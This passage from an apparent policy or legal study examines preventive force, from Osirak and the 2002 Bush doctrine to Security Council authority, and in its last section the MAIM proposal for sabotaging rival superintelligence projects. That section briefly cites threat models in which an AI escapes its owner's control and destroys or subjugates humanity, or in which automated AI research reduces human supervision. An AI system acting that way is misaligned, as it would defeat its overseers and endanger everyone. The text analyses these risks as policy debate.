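The muted reaction shows that a preventive strike can have few political consequences for the state that carries it out. Governments had little wish to defend a secret reactor, and Israel's silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. But a state that conceals its role in a strike cannot use it to establish a legal precedent.

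### How the 2002 strategy redefined imminence

In June 2002 President George W. Bush told the graduating class at West Point, the US military academy, that deterrence and containment were no longer enough. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Bush and Preventive War* (2007) notes that all presidents had reserved a right to act against an urgent and imminent threat. Bush went further by claiming a right to disarm an enemy whose weapons could threaten the United States in the future.

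His administration set out this policy, soon known as the Bush doctrine, in the National Security Strategy of September 2002. The key chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, begins its legal argument with the familiar claim that states need not suffer an attack before defending themselves against an imminent one. It notes that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of forces. It then argues that because terrorists and "rogue states" would use weapons that are easy to hide, the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives" of its enemies.

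That sentence changes what a government has to prove. Previously, a government showed that an attack was imminent with evidence that the enemy was preparing it. Under the 2002 wording, the evidence is the enemy's capabilities and general aims. A state could count as an imminent threat by that standard for decades without planning to attack anyone. Another passage in the strategy goes further and calls for stopping rogue states before they are "able to threaten or use" weapons of mass destruction.

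The strategy also argues that the greater the threat, the more compelling the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. Much of this is reasonable, since a government that knows an attack is coming does not need to know which port the enemy will choose, a point Bethlehem would later accept. But uncertainty about time and place is different from uncertainty about whether an attack will happen at all, and the strategy never says how sure a government must be that it will.

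Its account of deterrence has a similar gap. The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy*, which supports the policy, points out that Osama bin Laden and the Taliban could have expected the United States to respond to attacks but went ahead anyway. That is good evidence about al-Qaeda, which had no country of its own to protect, but weaker evidence about a government with cities and an army to lose. The administration connected the two by arguing that states that sponsor terrorists often also seek these weapons.

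The White House also worried that rogue states would use such weapons to stop the United States from "deterring or repelling" their aggression against others. This was probably its most realistic fear. But losing the freedom to intervene is not an armed attack, so it falls outside Article 51 even on a generous reading.

The strategy says that the United States will not use force against every emerging threat and that no nation should use "preemption" as a pretext for aggression, but it does not say how to recognise such a pretext.

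The administration published a new strategy in March 2006, three years after it invaded Iraq and failed to find the weapons it had expected. The strategy stated that "the place of preemption in our national security strategy remains the same". It kept the phrase about uncertainty of time and place, but put more weight on diplomacy and tied the use of force to what it called long-standing principles of self-defence. It still did not require evidence that an enemy had decided to attack.

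### The legal case for invading Iraq

Eckert and Mofidi, in *Doctrine or Doctrinaire* (2004), treat the March 2003 invasion of Iraq as the first test of the Bush doctrine and write that the administration justified it on grounds of "preemption". That fairly describes the administration's speeches. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said of Iraq's weapons, "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." But the administration's official legal ground for the invasion was different.

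The legal case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq rested on three Security Council resolutions. Resolution 678 of 1990 authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait. Resolution 687 of 1991 set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, who left in 1998. In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, the Council found Iraq in material breach of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences".

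William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, and his colleague Todd Buchwald explained the American argument in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law* (2003). They argued that Iraq's breach removed the basis of the ceasefire and so revived the authority to use force under Resolution 678. The United States and Britain had already bombed Iraq on this theory in 1993 and 1998. Taft and Buchwald wrote that preemption is sometimes lawful, depending on the circumstances. But they based their defence of the war on Iraq's past aggression and its defiance of the Security Council, not on a general right to disarm dangerous states.

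In Britain, Lord Goldsmith was more explicit. His confidential advice of 7 March 2003 rejected self-defence as a legal basis for the war because he saw no imminent threat. He understood that the United States was claiming a broad right to pre-empt future dangers, and advised that international law recognised no such right. He thought a reasonable case could be made that the earlier resolutions were enough, but he considered a new one the safest course. Ten days later he told Parliament, without expressing those doubts, that the three resolutions together authorised the war.

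France, Germany, Russia and China disagreed. Eckert and Mofidi find the four states' reading plausible, because Resolution 1441 neither mentioned military force nor used the phrase "all necessary means". Resolution 687 had also left any further steps to the Council. The United States and its allies sought another resolution but could not get enough votes. The objection looks right, since two members of the Council should not be able to revive a twelve-year-old authorisation that the others refuse to renew.

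Even so, the choice of argument matters for later cases. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice noted that the United States had sometimes given political reasons for intervening in other countries, such as their ideology or their armaments. The Court treated these as statements of policy, not as claims that the law had changed. Bush's speeches about Iraq can be read in the same way. The invasion came six months after his government published its new strategy and was an ideal opportunity to turn that strategy into a legal claim, but the government relied on Security Council resolutions instead. If that argument was wrong, the invasion was unlawful, but it still did not set a precedent for preventive self-defence. Finucane draws the same distinction between policy and legal claims in Just Security and holds that the US government has never adopted the preventive theory.

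That last claim needs some qualification, because the 2002 strategy discussed international law and called for a change in how states understand imminence. The US letter to the Security Council in March 2003 also mentioned defending the United States against the threat from Iraq. The administration kept the self-defence argument available without making its legal case depend on it.

### A rule that any rival could use

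The main objection to a right of preventive force is that every state would have it. In the UN Security Council debate over Osirak, Iraq's foreign minister pointed to Israel's own reactor at Dimona, which had been running since 1964 and, he said, could produce enough plutonium for a bomb each year. He cited a 1974 CIA document that judged Israel to have nuclear weapons already. Israel was Iraq's declared enemy and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire such weapons. If a dangerous capability in hostile hands justifies an attack, Iraq had a better case for bombing Dimona than Israel had for bombing Osirak, because Israel's capability was further advanced.

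India and Pakistan could each have used the same argument in the 1980s. A state that fears a preventive strike could also treat its rival's bombers as the dangerous capability and strike them first.

Defenders answer that the right would apply only to a special kind of state. Blum stressed that Iraq had fought wars against Israel and openly wished to destroy it. The 2002 strategy says rogue states threaten their neighbours, violate treaties, seek weapons of mass destruction, sponsor terrorism and hate the United States "and everything for which it stands". These descriptions suggest three possible limits: a record of aggression, a declared intent to attack, and a breach of treaty.

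Requiring a record of aggression would rule out strikes on peaceful countries but still allow them against many others. Most states with powerful armies have used them in ways their enemies call aggression, including the states that have claimed a right of preventive force. Such a record also changes slowly, so it cannot show why a strike is necessary this year when it was not last year.

Declared intent is a better limit. Few governments announce that a neighbour should cease to exist, but Iraq had said this of Israel. The limit would also have kept Iraq from using the doctrine against Dimona, since Israel had made no such threat against Iraq. But leaders often make threats to please an audience at home, and a government that means to attack has good reason to keep quiet. A rule based on declarations would therefore expose governments that make open threats to attack, while protecting those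 that hide their plans.

Requiring a breach of treaty has the advantage that someone other than the striking state can establish whether one has occurred. The requirement would also have ruled out the raid on Osirak, because the IAEA had found no breach. Blum answered that the inspections were too weak to be trusted. He may have been right, but his argument left the decision to Israel. In Syria's case, the finding of a breach came almost four years after the bombing. The requirement is also unfair to states that accept inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they could build nuclear weapons without breaching it, while a state that had joined could be bombed for doing much less.

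The rule would be narrow enough to prevent most abuse only if it required all three conditions. Even then, it would allow a government to kill people in another country without evidence of a planned attack. The conditions would also do little to restrain a state that decided for itself whether its enemy had met them, and neither Begin nor Bush offered to let anyone else decide.

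## Preventive force only with collective authority

On the fifth view, force against a distant danger can be right, but the government that fears the danger may not order it alone. Supporters accept much of the case for acting early, including the worry that nobody will be able to stop a weapon once it is finished. They object to letting the state that wants to strike also judge the evidence. The Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981, but it could lawfully have authorised one itself.

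### The steps of Chapter VII

Article 1 of the United Nations Charter calls for collective measures for the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace", so the drafters plainly expected the Security Council to act before a war began. Chapter VII of the Charter sets out the enforcement procedure.

Article 39 does not require an attack to be imminent, but the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The National (2026) points out that the Charter defines none of these three terms. The drafters wanted the Council to be able to respond to dangers they had not foreseen, but in practice each finding depends on the interests of the five permanent members. The Council has found threats to the peace in civil wars as well as in wars between states. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*,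 a guide to the Council's practice, it has also treated general dangers such as terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction as threats to the peace.

Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire or a withdrawal of troops, to keep the situation from getting worse while it decides what to do. Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, usually sanctions, which range from arms embargoes and travel bans to a complete halt in trade.

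Article 42 allows force if the Council considers that measures short of force, such as sanctions, "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council therefore does not have to try sanctions first, much as Green found that a state defending itself need not attempt hopeless diplomacy. A decision requires nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. The target state cannot object that its laboratories are a domestic matter, because Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter exempts Chapter VII enforcement from the rule against interfering in a state's internal affairs.

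The drafters also expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal under special agreements. Governments never concluded those agreements, so the Council authorises willing states to use force instead. The country most afraid of a weapons programme would probably carry out any strike the Council approved, and the Council would have more control over the permission than over the campaign. In 2003 the United States and Britain still relied on a 1990 resolution authorising force to free Kuwait. An authorisation that named its target and expired after a few months would be harder to stretch.

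### Early action without force

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540*, which declares the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security. It requires every state not to help non-state actors obtain such weapons, to outlaw attempts to make or acquire them, and to guard the relevant materials and control their export. A committee of the Council monitors compliance.

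Most Chapter VII resolutions deal with a particular crisis. In *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) describe Resolution 1540 as responding to, or anticipating, a threat that was real but less specific than usual. It was only the second time the Council had laid down general rules, after a resolution on terrorism adopted weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate and bound only the states that joined, whereas Chapter VII decisions bind all UN members and override their other treaty obligations.

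Some governments disliked the Security Council's fifteen members legislating for all states. India's delegate asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan feared that the reference to Chapter VII, together with a phrase about combating threats "by all means", might later serve as an excuse for force. Britain answered that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision, and Germany said that the resolution did not provide for unilateral enforcement. These assurances imply that a finding of a threat to the peace does not by itself entitle any state to attack.

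Resolution 1540 is good evidence that the Security Council may act long before an attack is near, but it only imposed legal duties. The Council has answered the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran with sanctions. The Charter clearly gives the Council the power to order a preventive strike on a weapons programme, but there is hardly any practice to show how it would use that power.

### The High-level Panel of 2004

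After the invasion of Iraq, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, asked a panel of senior statesmen and officials to review the system of collective security. The High-level Panel reported in December 2004. It accepted that a state may act first against an imminent attack, and Non-Aligned governments complained about this. The Panel said that a state fearing a more distant threat, such as a hostile neighbour acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons, should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force at any time. It thought the risk to world order was too great for states to take such action alone: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

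The Panel reasoned that if the Council refused, there would "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to reconsider force. This is convincing for a laboratory that may produce a weapon in ten years, but less so for the half-finished warheads, where the last chance to strike may be only weeks away. A state whose request fails may then have to rely on deterring an enemy that already has the weapons. The Panel could reply that states have lived with this danger before, but it would have to accept that waiting carries risk.

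The Panel also separated the question of whether force is legal from the question of whether it is wise. It proposed that the Council consider at least five criteria before authorising force:

1. Seriousness of threat: is the threatened harm clear and grave enough to justify military force?
2. Proper purpose: is the main aim to stop that threat, whatever other motives the states involved may have?
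3. Last resort: has the Council explored every non-military option, and are there reasonable grounds for thinking that none would work?
4. Proportional means: are the scale, duration and intensity of the operation the minimum needed?
5. Balance of consequences: does the operation have a reasonable chance of success, and would acting probably do no more harm than not acting?

The raid on Osirak would have largely met the test of proportional means, since it was brief and aimed at one installation. It would have had difficulty meeting the test of last resort, because other ways of stopping the reactor remained, and the Panel's further requirement of credible evidence of both capability and specific intent. The balance of consequences is a useful additional test, since a strike against a real danger can still leave everybody worse off.

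The Panel hoped its criteria would make agreement in the Council more likely, but did not expect them to yield automatic answers. An essay from the Hoover Institution objects that the Panel treated a clash of interests as a problem of language and ignored the incentives that states respond to. That criticism is fair if the five questions are taken alone, because a government that wants a war can answer all of them in its own favour and faces no penalty if its answers turn out to be false.

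### Making governments pay for bad forecasts

Buchanan and Keohane (2004) had proposed a scheme earlier that year that tries to supply the missing incentives. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, they argue that preventive war can be justified, but only within institutions that protect weak countries from unjustified attack. They start from the human rights of everyone affected, including people in the target country.

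A state proposing preventive force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body examine the case after the strike. That body would compare what governments had said beforehand with what was found, and judge whether the force was proportionate. The states that attacked would face penalties if the evidence had been wrong or the force excessive, while those that had opposed action would face them if the threat had been real.

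*Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018), a critical study of such schemes, describes how this would work in both directions. States that struck with good reason would have performed a public service, so those that stayed out could be made to help pay for reconstruction or keep the peace. Buchanan and Keohane also consider that a powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay. Before striking, it could deposit assets with a third party, as the United States and Iran did in the 1981 settlement that ended the hostage crisis. To stop a permanent member from vetoing the review of its own war, the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, which would exempt them from the veto.

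A penalty for hitting a harmless target raises how sure a government must be before it gains from striking. Suppose that destroying a real weapons laboratory is worth 100 units to a government, that destroying a harmless one is worth 10 because it weakens a rival, and that carrying out the raid subtracts 20 in either case. Without a penalty, the government can expect to gain from a strike if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is making weapons is above 11 per cent. With a penalty of 60 units for hitting a harmless laboratory, the chance must be above 47 per cent. The penalty would therefore deter a government that is 30 per cent sure, but not one that is 90 per cent sure.

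The penalty also makes a government's claims easier to believe. Other states cannot see its secret intelligence, just as the buyer of a used car doesn't know what the seller knows about the engine. Buchanan and Keohane cite the classic study of this problem, George Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons". A seller who offers a guarantee has a reason to be honest, and so does a government that has put its own money at risk. A government that accepted this risk could hope that other states would share the cost of the war. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised, while the United States was paying more than 80 per cent of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

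The scheme works only if the reviewers can find out who was right. They could have done so in Iraq, where the question was largely whether certain weapons existed. After the raid on al-Kibar, the IAEA needed years to identify the ruined building, and no inspection of the ruins could have established whether Syria would have used a bomb. Reviewers can therefore punish false statements about facts much more reliably than bad forecasts of what an enemy would have done. Penalising a state for opposing a strike would be harder still, because a threat that has not materialised after five years may still do so later.

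Banta collects several other objections. Richard Tuck and Nicholas Rengger doubt that powerful states would accept the penalties unless the reviewers had something close to the authority of a world government. Buchanan replies that states contemplating preventive force need credibility and allies, which gives them a reason to submit, and that weaker states would join to restrain them. This seems optimistic about a state strong enough to fight alone. David Luban, a philosopher who sympathises with the multilateral approach, points out that the institutions do not exist and may not for a long time.

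Banta himself objects that the scheme pays too little attention to what happens after the war. He imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq under its rules and concludes that they would not have reduced the harm that followed by enough to make the war proportionate. The objection applies most strongly to wars to overthrow a government and less to a raid on a single building.

If the Council blocked a proposal, Buchanan and Keohane would have let its supporters take it to a coalition of democratic states with its own reviews and penalties. They later had doubts. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later article about humanitarian crises and the protection of democracies, they observe that democratic leaders answer to their own voters and may discount the harm they do to foreigners. China and Russia would probably see the coalition as an alliance against them, which could damage cooperation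 on other problems. The mild reactions of many democracies to the 2026 war on Iran add to these doubts.

### Consent given in advance

States could also agree by treaty, before any dispute arises, to let other members use force on their territory in defined circumstances. An intervention would then rest on the target's consent. The best-known example is Article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act of the African Union, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Union's assembly must decide whether to intervene, and the same article forbids members to use force against one another on their own.

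Article 4(h) shows how states might consent to intervention in advance, but it covers atrocities, not weapons programmes. Its legality is also disputed. Amvane (2015), in *Intervention pursuant to article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act*, notes that the article does not specify whether the Union needs Security Council authorisation before it acts. The UN Charter requires such authorisation for enforcement by regional organisations, so the legality of an intervention depends largely on whether it still counts as enforcement when the target state agreed to it in advance.

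Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* identifies a deeper difficulty, which is that the ban on force is a peremptory rule that states cannot set aside by treaty. One possible answer is that the ban on atrocities is also peremptory, so a rule allowing force to prevent them might be valid, although it is uncertain whether the law has reached that point. This answer would do little for a treaty against dangerous technology, since no peremptory rule forbids states from building a laboratory.

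Lawyers also disagree about whether a government can withdraw its consent. The Institut de Droit International's *10th Commission* (2011), on military assistance at a state's request, would require a new request in each case, even where a treaty already provides for help. The state could withdraw that request. Under that approach, advance consent gives no right to act if the government objects at the time.

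Buchanan and Keohane propose a compromise for fragile democracies that want protection against coups. An elected government could authorise named states to intervene if it were overthrown by force. Any later legitimate government could cancel the arrangement, but coup leaders could not. The Security Council could also void it by a procedural vote, which permanent members cannot veto.

This solution does not work well for weapons programmes, because the government that consented is usually the one building the weapon. A treaty could require members to give several months' notice before withdrawing, which would leave time for inspections and sanctions. But if the law lets a government revoke its consent to force at any time, the treaty might still not justify force against a government that had done so.

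A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. If a hundred states agree that they may bomb one another's secret laboratories, they gain no right to bomb a laboratory in a state outside the agreement. A treaty to halt work on superintelligence would have the same limit. Pakistan insisted on this principle during the debate on Resolution 1540, when it said that the control lists of small groups of exporting states could not be imposed on countries outside those groups. Members of a treaty can refuse to trade with an outsider or offer it reasons to join, but they need Security Council authorization or a valid claim of self-defence to use force against it.

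### The veto

Because of the veto, a state facing a real danger may present excellent evidence to the Council and still be refused for unrelated reasons. Buchanan and Keohane add that permanent members seldom suffer for misusing the veto.

One reply is that without the veto, the Council could order force over the objections of a nuclear power, and a vote meant to prevent one war might start a larger one. Inis Claude, a scholar of international organisation whom Buchanan and Keohane cite, compared the veto to a fuse that cuts the current before the wiring catches fire. The risk of a larger war is a good reason to accept the veto when the target is a permanent member or its close ally, but not when a permanent member protects a small client in return for a commercial favour.

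In *Through the Looking Glass* (2020), Oakley treats the veto as a reason to rely on self-defence. When a veto blocks action in a humanitarian crisis, he would rather states argued openly that force is necessary for their national security than broke the law while others ignored it. He worries that tolerating illegality encourages further abuse. But his solution returns the decision to the state that wants to use force, which the demand for collective authority was meant to prevent.

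Buchanan and Keohane hold that the Council is legitimate but has no exclusive right to decide. It has repeatedly failed to stop mass killing, worst of all in Rwanda in 1994, and reform of the veto is unlikely. They conclude that states may try to build a better institution if it has a reasonable chance of working and does not create unacceptable risks. This argument is stronger for atrocities than for preventive force. In Rwanda the killing was under way while the Council hesitated. In 2003 the Council was asked to act on a forecast about Iraq's weapons, and its refusal to authorise an invasion looked wiser after no such weapons were found. A blocked vote is therefore not always a failure, although one case cannot show that the Council would usually be right to refuse.

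The Panel proposed reforming the Council instead of bypassing it. Even a better Council would constrain states unequally as long as the veto remained. A permanent member that attacks without authorisation can veto the Council's response, while any other state needs a permanent member to do so on its behalf. If the dangerous programme belongs to a permanent member, that member can veto both force and sanctions, which leaves other states to bargain with it or deter it.

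## Sabotage of rival AI projects and the case against it

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and either can veto any Security Council action against its laboratories. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the US-based Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that the great powers deter one another instead. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to reach superintelligence alone would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

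### Why rivals would not wait

A government has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. If the rival kept control, its AI scientists and engineers could develop weapons faster than anyone could copy or counter them, and might find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival lost control, the AI itself might destroy or subjugate everyone, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore think the project threatens other states whatever its owner intends. Promises of peaceful use would hardly help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such assurances from America would not comfort Russia.

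They regard automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement, as the most likely route to such dominance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. A country that managed this might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It would also give its AI systems the most freedom when people supervised them least. Hendrycks and Khoja name automated AI research as an activity that should provoke sabotage.

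The proposed responses escalate from espionage, which governments already practise, through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the milder responses gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether it needs to go further. Governments would also tell one another which projects they would not tolerate, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals became alarmed.

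Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, and they expect that no great power would let another dominate it without acting. On this view, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and can choose only whether to follow known rules or improvise. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates this prediction from the recommendation that states should make such a balance more stable, and it is possible to accept one and reject the other.

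### Would superintelligence bring domination?

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote an earlier critique with Peter Wildeford, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They doubt that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world. In 2025 China was only about six months behind the United States, and if progress stayed fairly steady, neither might ever gain a large lead. A country that fell behind could steal the leader's model. Nuclear powers could probably also protect their weapons well enough to retaliate.

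Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, explain why even a very capable AI might find nuclear weapons hard to neutralise. The weapons are not networked, much of the technology dates from the 1950s, and submarines hide hundreds of feet down, where churning water limits what any sensor can detect. Goldstein and Salib do not consider the matter settled, but if nuclear deterrence holds, the country that loses the AI race could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. If deterrence seemed about to fail, frightened governments might authorise more people to order a launch, or might build systems that fire automatically. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

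Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, expects superintelligence to come in many small, uneven steps. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that biology and strategic decisions are too complex for raw intelligence to master quickly. Scientists would still have to test discoveries, and factories would have to make the resulting products. There may never be a moment when one side could impose its will on the other.

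A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article agrees that rivals would have less reason for sabotage if they were confident that the gap would stay small. But if research speeds up, a lead of a few months may represent what used to be years of progress. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most leading AI companies are planning for automated research, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

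Being unable to rule out a disaster is a good reason to prepare for one, but a government can do that by spying, protecting its missiles or improving its own AI. It needs a stronger justification for bombing a data centre. And if Goldstein and Salib are right about submarines, a state losing the AI race would mainly be defending its influence abroad. Article 51 does not protect such influence, just as it did not protect the freedom to intervene that the Bush administration feared losing.

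### Would the threat work?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had already criticised MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it.

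Rehman and his colleagues also observed that a state that stops its project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, because either way it loses the programme. Suppose sabotage would succeed four times in five. A state that stops gives up superintelligence for certain, while one that carries on has a one-in-five chance of getting it and risks little but the extra money. Its rivals would have to threaten some further harm to make stopping the better choice.

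David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He distinguishes denial, which deters a state by making its project likely to fail, from punishment, which deters it by threatening harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. He thinks sabotage can only delay a project, because developers can restore a saved version of their model and attackers would struggle to reach enough of the hardware. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and AI development slowed but never stopped, though he admits the sample is small. If denial is unreliable, a state must fall back on punishment, which carries a much greater danger of a wider war.

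Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI depends on data centres worth billions of dollars, which are too big and too hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money away from research. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It could slow the rival down and steer it away from the riskiest methods, and a rival that ignored every warning would have shown its intentions.

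This answers the objection that MAIM would be useless, but it also gives the policy a more modest aim. A strike that permanently destroys a project is easier to defend as necessary than one that sets it back a few months, especially if the owner then rebuilds in secret.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible warning of an attack, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether the means of retaliation would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether the owner could keep control of its weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of this is irrelevant because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They argue that states would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, and that the fear of disruption can deter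 even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about how the policy would work, but their answer weakens their legal case. A country that retaliates after a nuclear strike is responding to an armed attack, whereas a saboteur under MAIM acts first. They themselves compare this to the American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme.

### Would the threat lead to war?

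A state might also be deterred from carrying out the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Defenders of MAIM answer that nobody would begin with missiles, and that a series of small steps would show how serious the saboteur was. But each step would also give the other side a reason to retaliate.

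Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity and have to decide whether to attack based on poor evidence. Abecassis shares part of this worry, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself. A country with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leader. They think agreed limits and inspections would make that less likely.

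MAIM did not create the fear of falling behind, but a government that announces a policy of attacking first gives its rivals a reason to hide their laboratories, which leaves everyone less well informed. Inspections would prevent this only if they began before a crisis, and a government may not agree to them if it thinks they will give its enemy a list of targets.

RAND's alternatives are meant to make attack pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each watches the other closely and avoids falling far behind. Both would disperse and protect their data centres and keep the ability to retaliate. He argues that Cold War deterrence worked because each side could strike back, not because each kept threatening to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,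 2026) also draws on the Cold War. Its aim is for the United States to avoid disaster whoever develops AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons.

The two camps disagree most sharply about protecting data centres. Mazarr thinks protection can calm both sides, because neither would fear a crippling first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think a heavily protected, secretive project would cause panic, and they would treat it as evidence of hostile intent if its owner also refused to negotiate. Who is right depends largely on how fast AI improves. A protected data centre threatens nobody in particular if progress is gradual, but if automated research can produce an unbeatable lead within months, protection may shelter the project that others most need to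 stop.

Abecassis thinks MAIM would intervene too late. By the time AI systems are doing all the research, rivals might have only days or weeks to react, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years. He would set the limits earlier, on things that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all. His starting point is a 2023 article in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who called for an international moratorium and said that participating countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Although MIRI and RAND both criticise MAIM, their positions therefore differ much more from each other than either does from MAIM.

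### A one-in-four chance

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three steps. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the potential saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
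3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. Delaney gives the first step the highest probability because he expects China to understand AI better as its effects spread, but many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. The strategic logic of the second step seems strong to him, but leaders may find it hard to give the order unless the two countries are already fighting, perhaps over Taiwan. On the third step, most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, but hawks could present any deal as surrender. China could make a deal easier by limiting its own AI too.

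If Delaney became certain of the first step, the total would rise to 36 per cent. Certainty about either the second or the third would raise it to 42 per cent, so by arithmetic alone those two matter equally, and slightly more than the first. But the third step, the American response, affects the estimate most because it also influences the second. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. If the chance that Washington would back down fell from 60 to 40 per cent and nothing else changed, the total would be about 17 per cent. If China became more cautious as a result, and its chance of attacking fell to 45 per cent, the total would be under 13 per cent.

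The same numbers imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks, causes a serious delay and finds that the United States will not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). A larger war is most likely in this case, and Delaney's figures make success only one and a half times as likely as this continued confrontation. The calculation also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat works so well that China never has to carry it out. Delaney says that such threats could discourage an American race in the first place, but his second step counts only sabotage that causes a delay. The chance that MAIM restrains the United States could therefore be higher than 25 per cent, even if every number is right.

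### Is training a model an attack?

Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the same words apply to a bid for total dominance, and that threatening to stop one is self-defence. They say that pursuing such dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They concede that few people see it that way yet, but expect opinion to change as security experts come to understand the stakes. They note that people in 1930 would have found nuclear deterrence absurd too.

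"Act of war" is a political description, whereas Article 51 requires an armed attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen find it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States. That seems right for training, even of a very powerful model, because training attacks nobody and the government may not have decided how to use the model. If the government later used it to disable another country's air defences before an invasion, that could be an armed attack.

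The last-chance standard adds little to the case for sabotage. Superintelligence might well end a rival's chance to defend itself, and Hendrycks and Khoja could argue that the rival must act before then. But Schmitt's test also requires that the owner be irrevocably committed to attack, and they argue only that nobody could trust the owner. Washington made the same argument about Iran in June 2025. Only the view that states may destroy a growing capability clearly covers a data centre where a model is still training.

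MAIM avoids one weakness of the Bush and Begin doctrines because it is mutual. A government that adopted it would have to accept that rivals could sabotage its own laboratories. States could in principle make this a new rule of customary international law, but the White House seems very unlikely to tell the Security Council that China may lawfully bomb a data centre in Virginia.

The case for self-defence is even weaker against an AI project that might escape its owner's control. Other states may be in great danger, but self-defence requires an armed attack, and a government that runs such a project carelessly is not attacking them.

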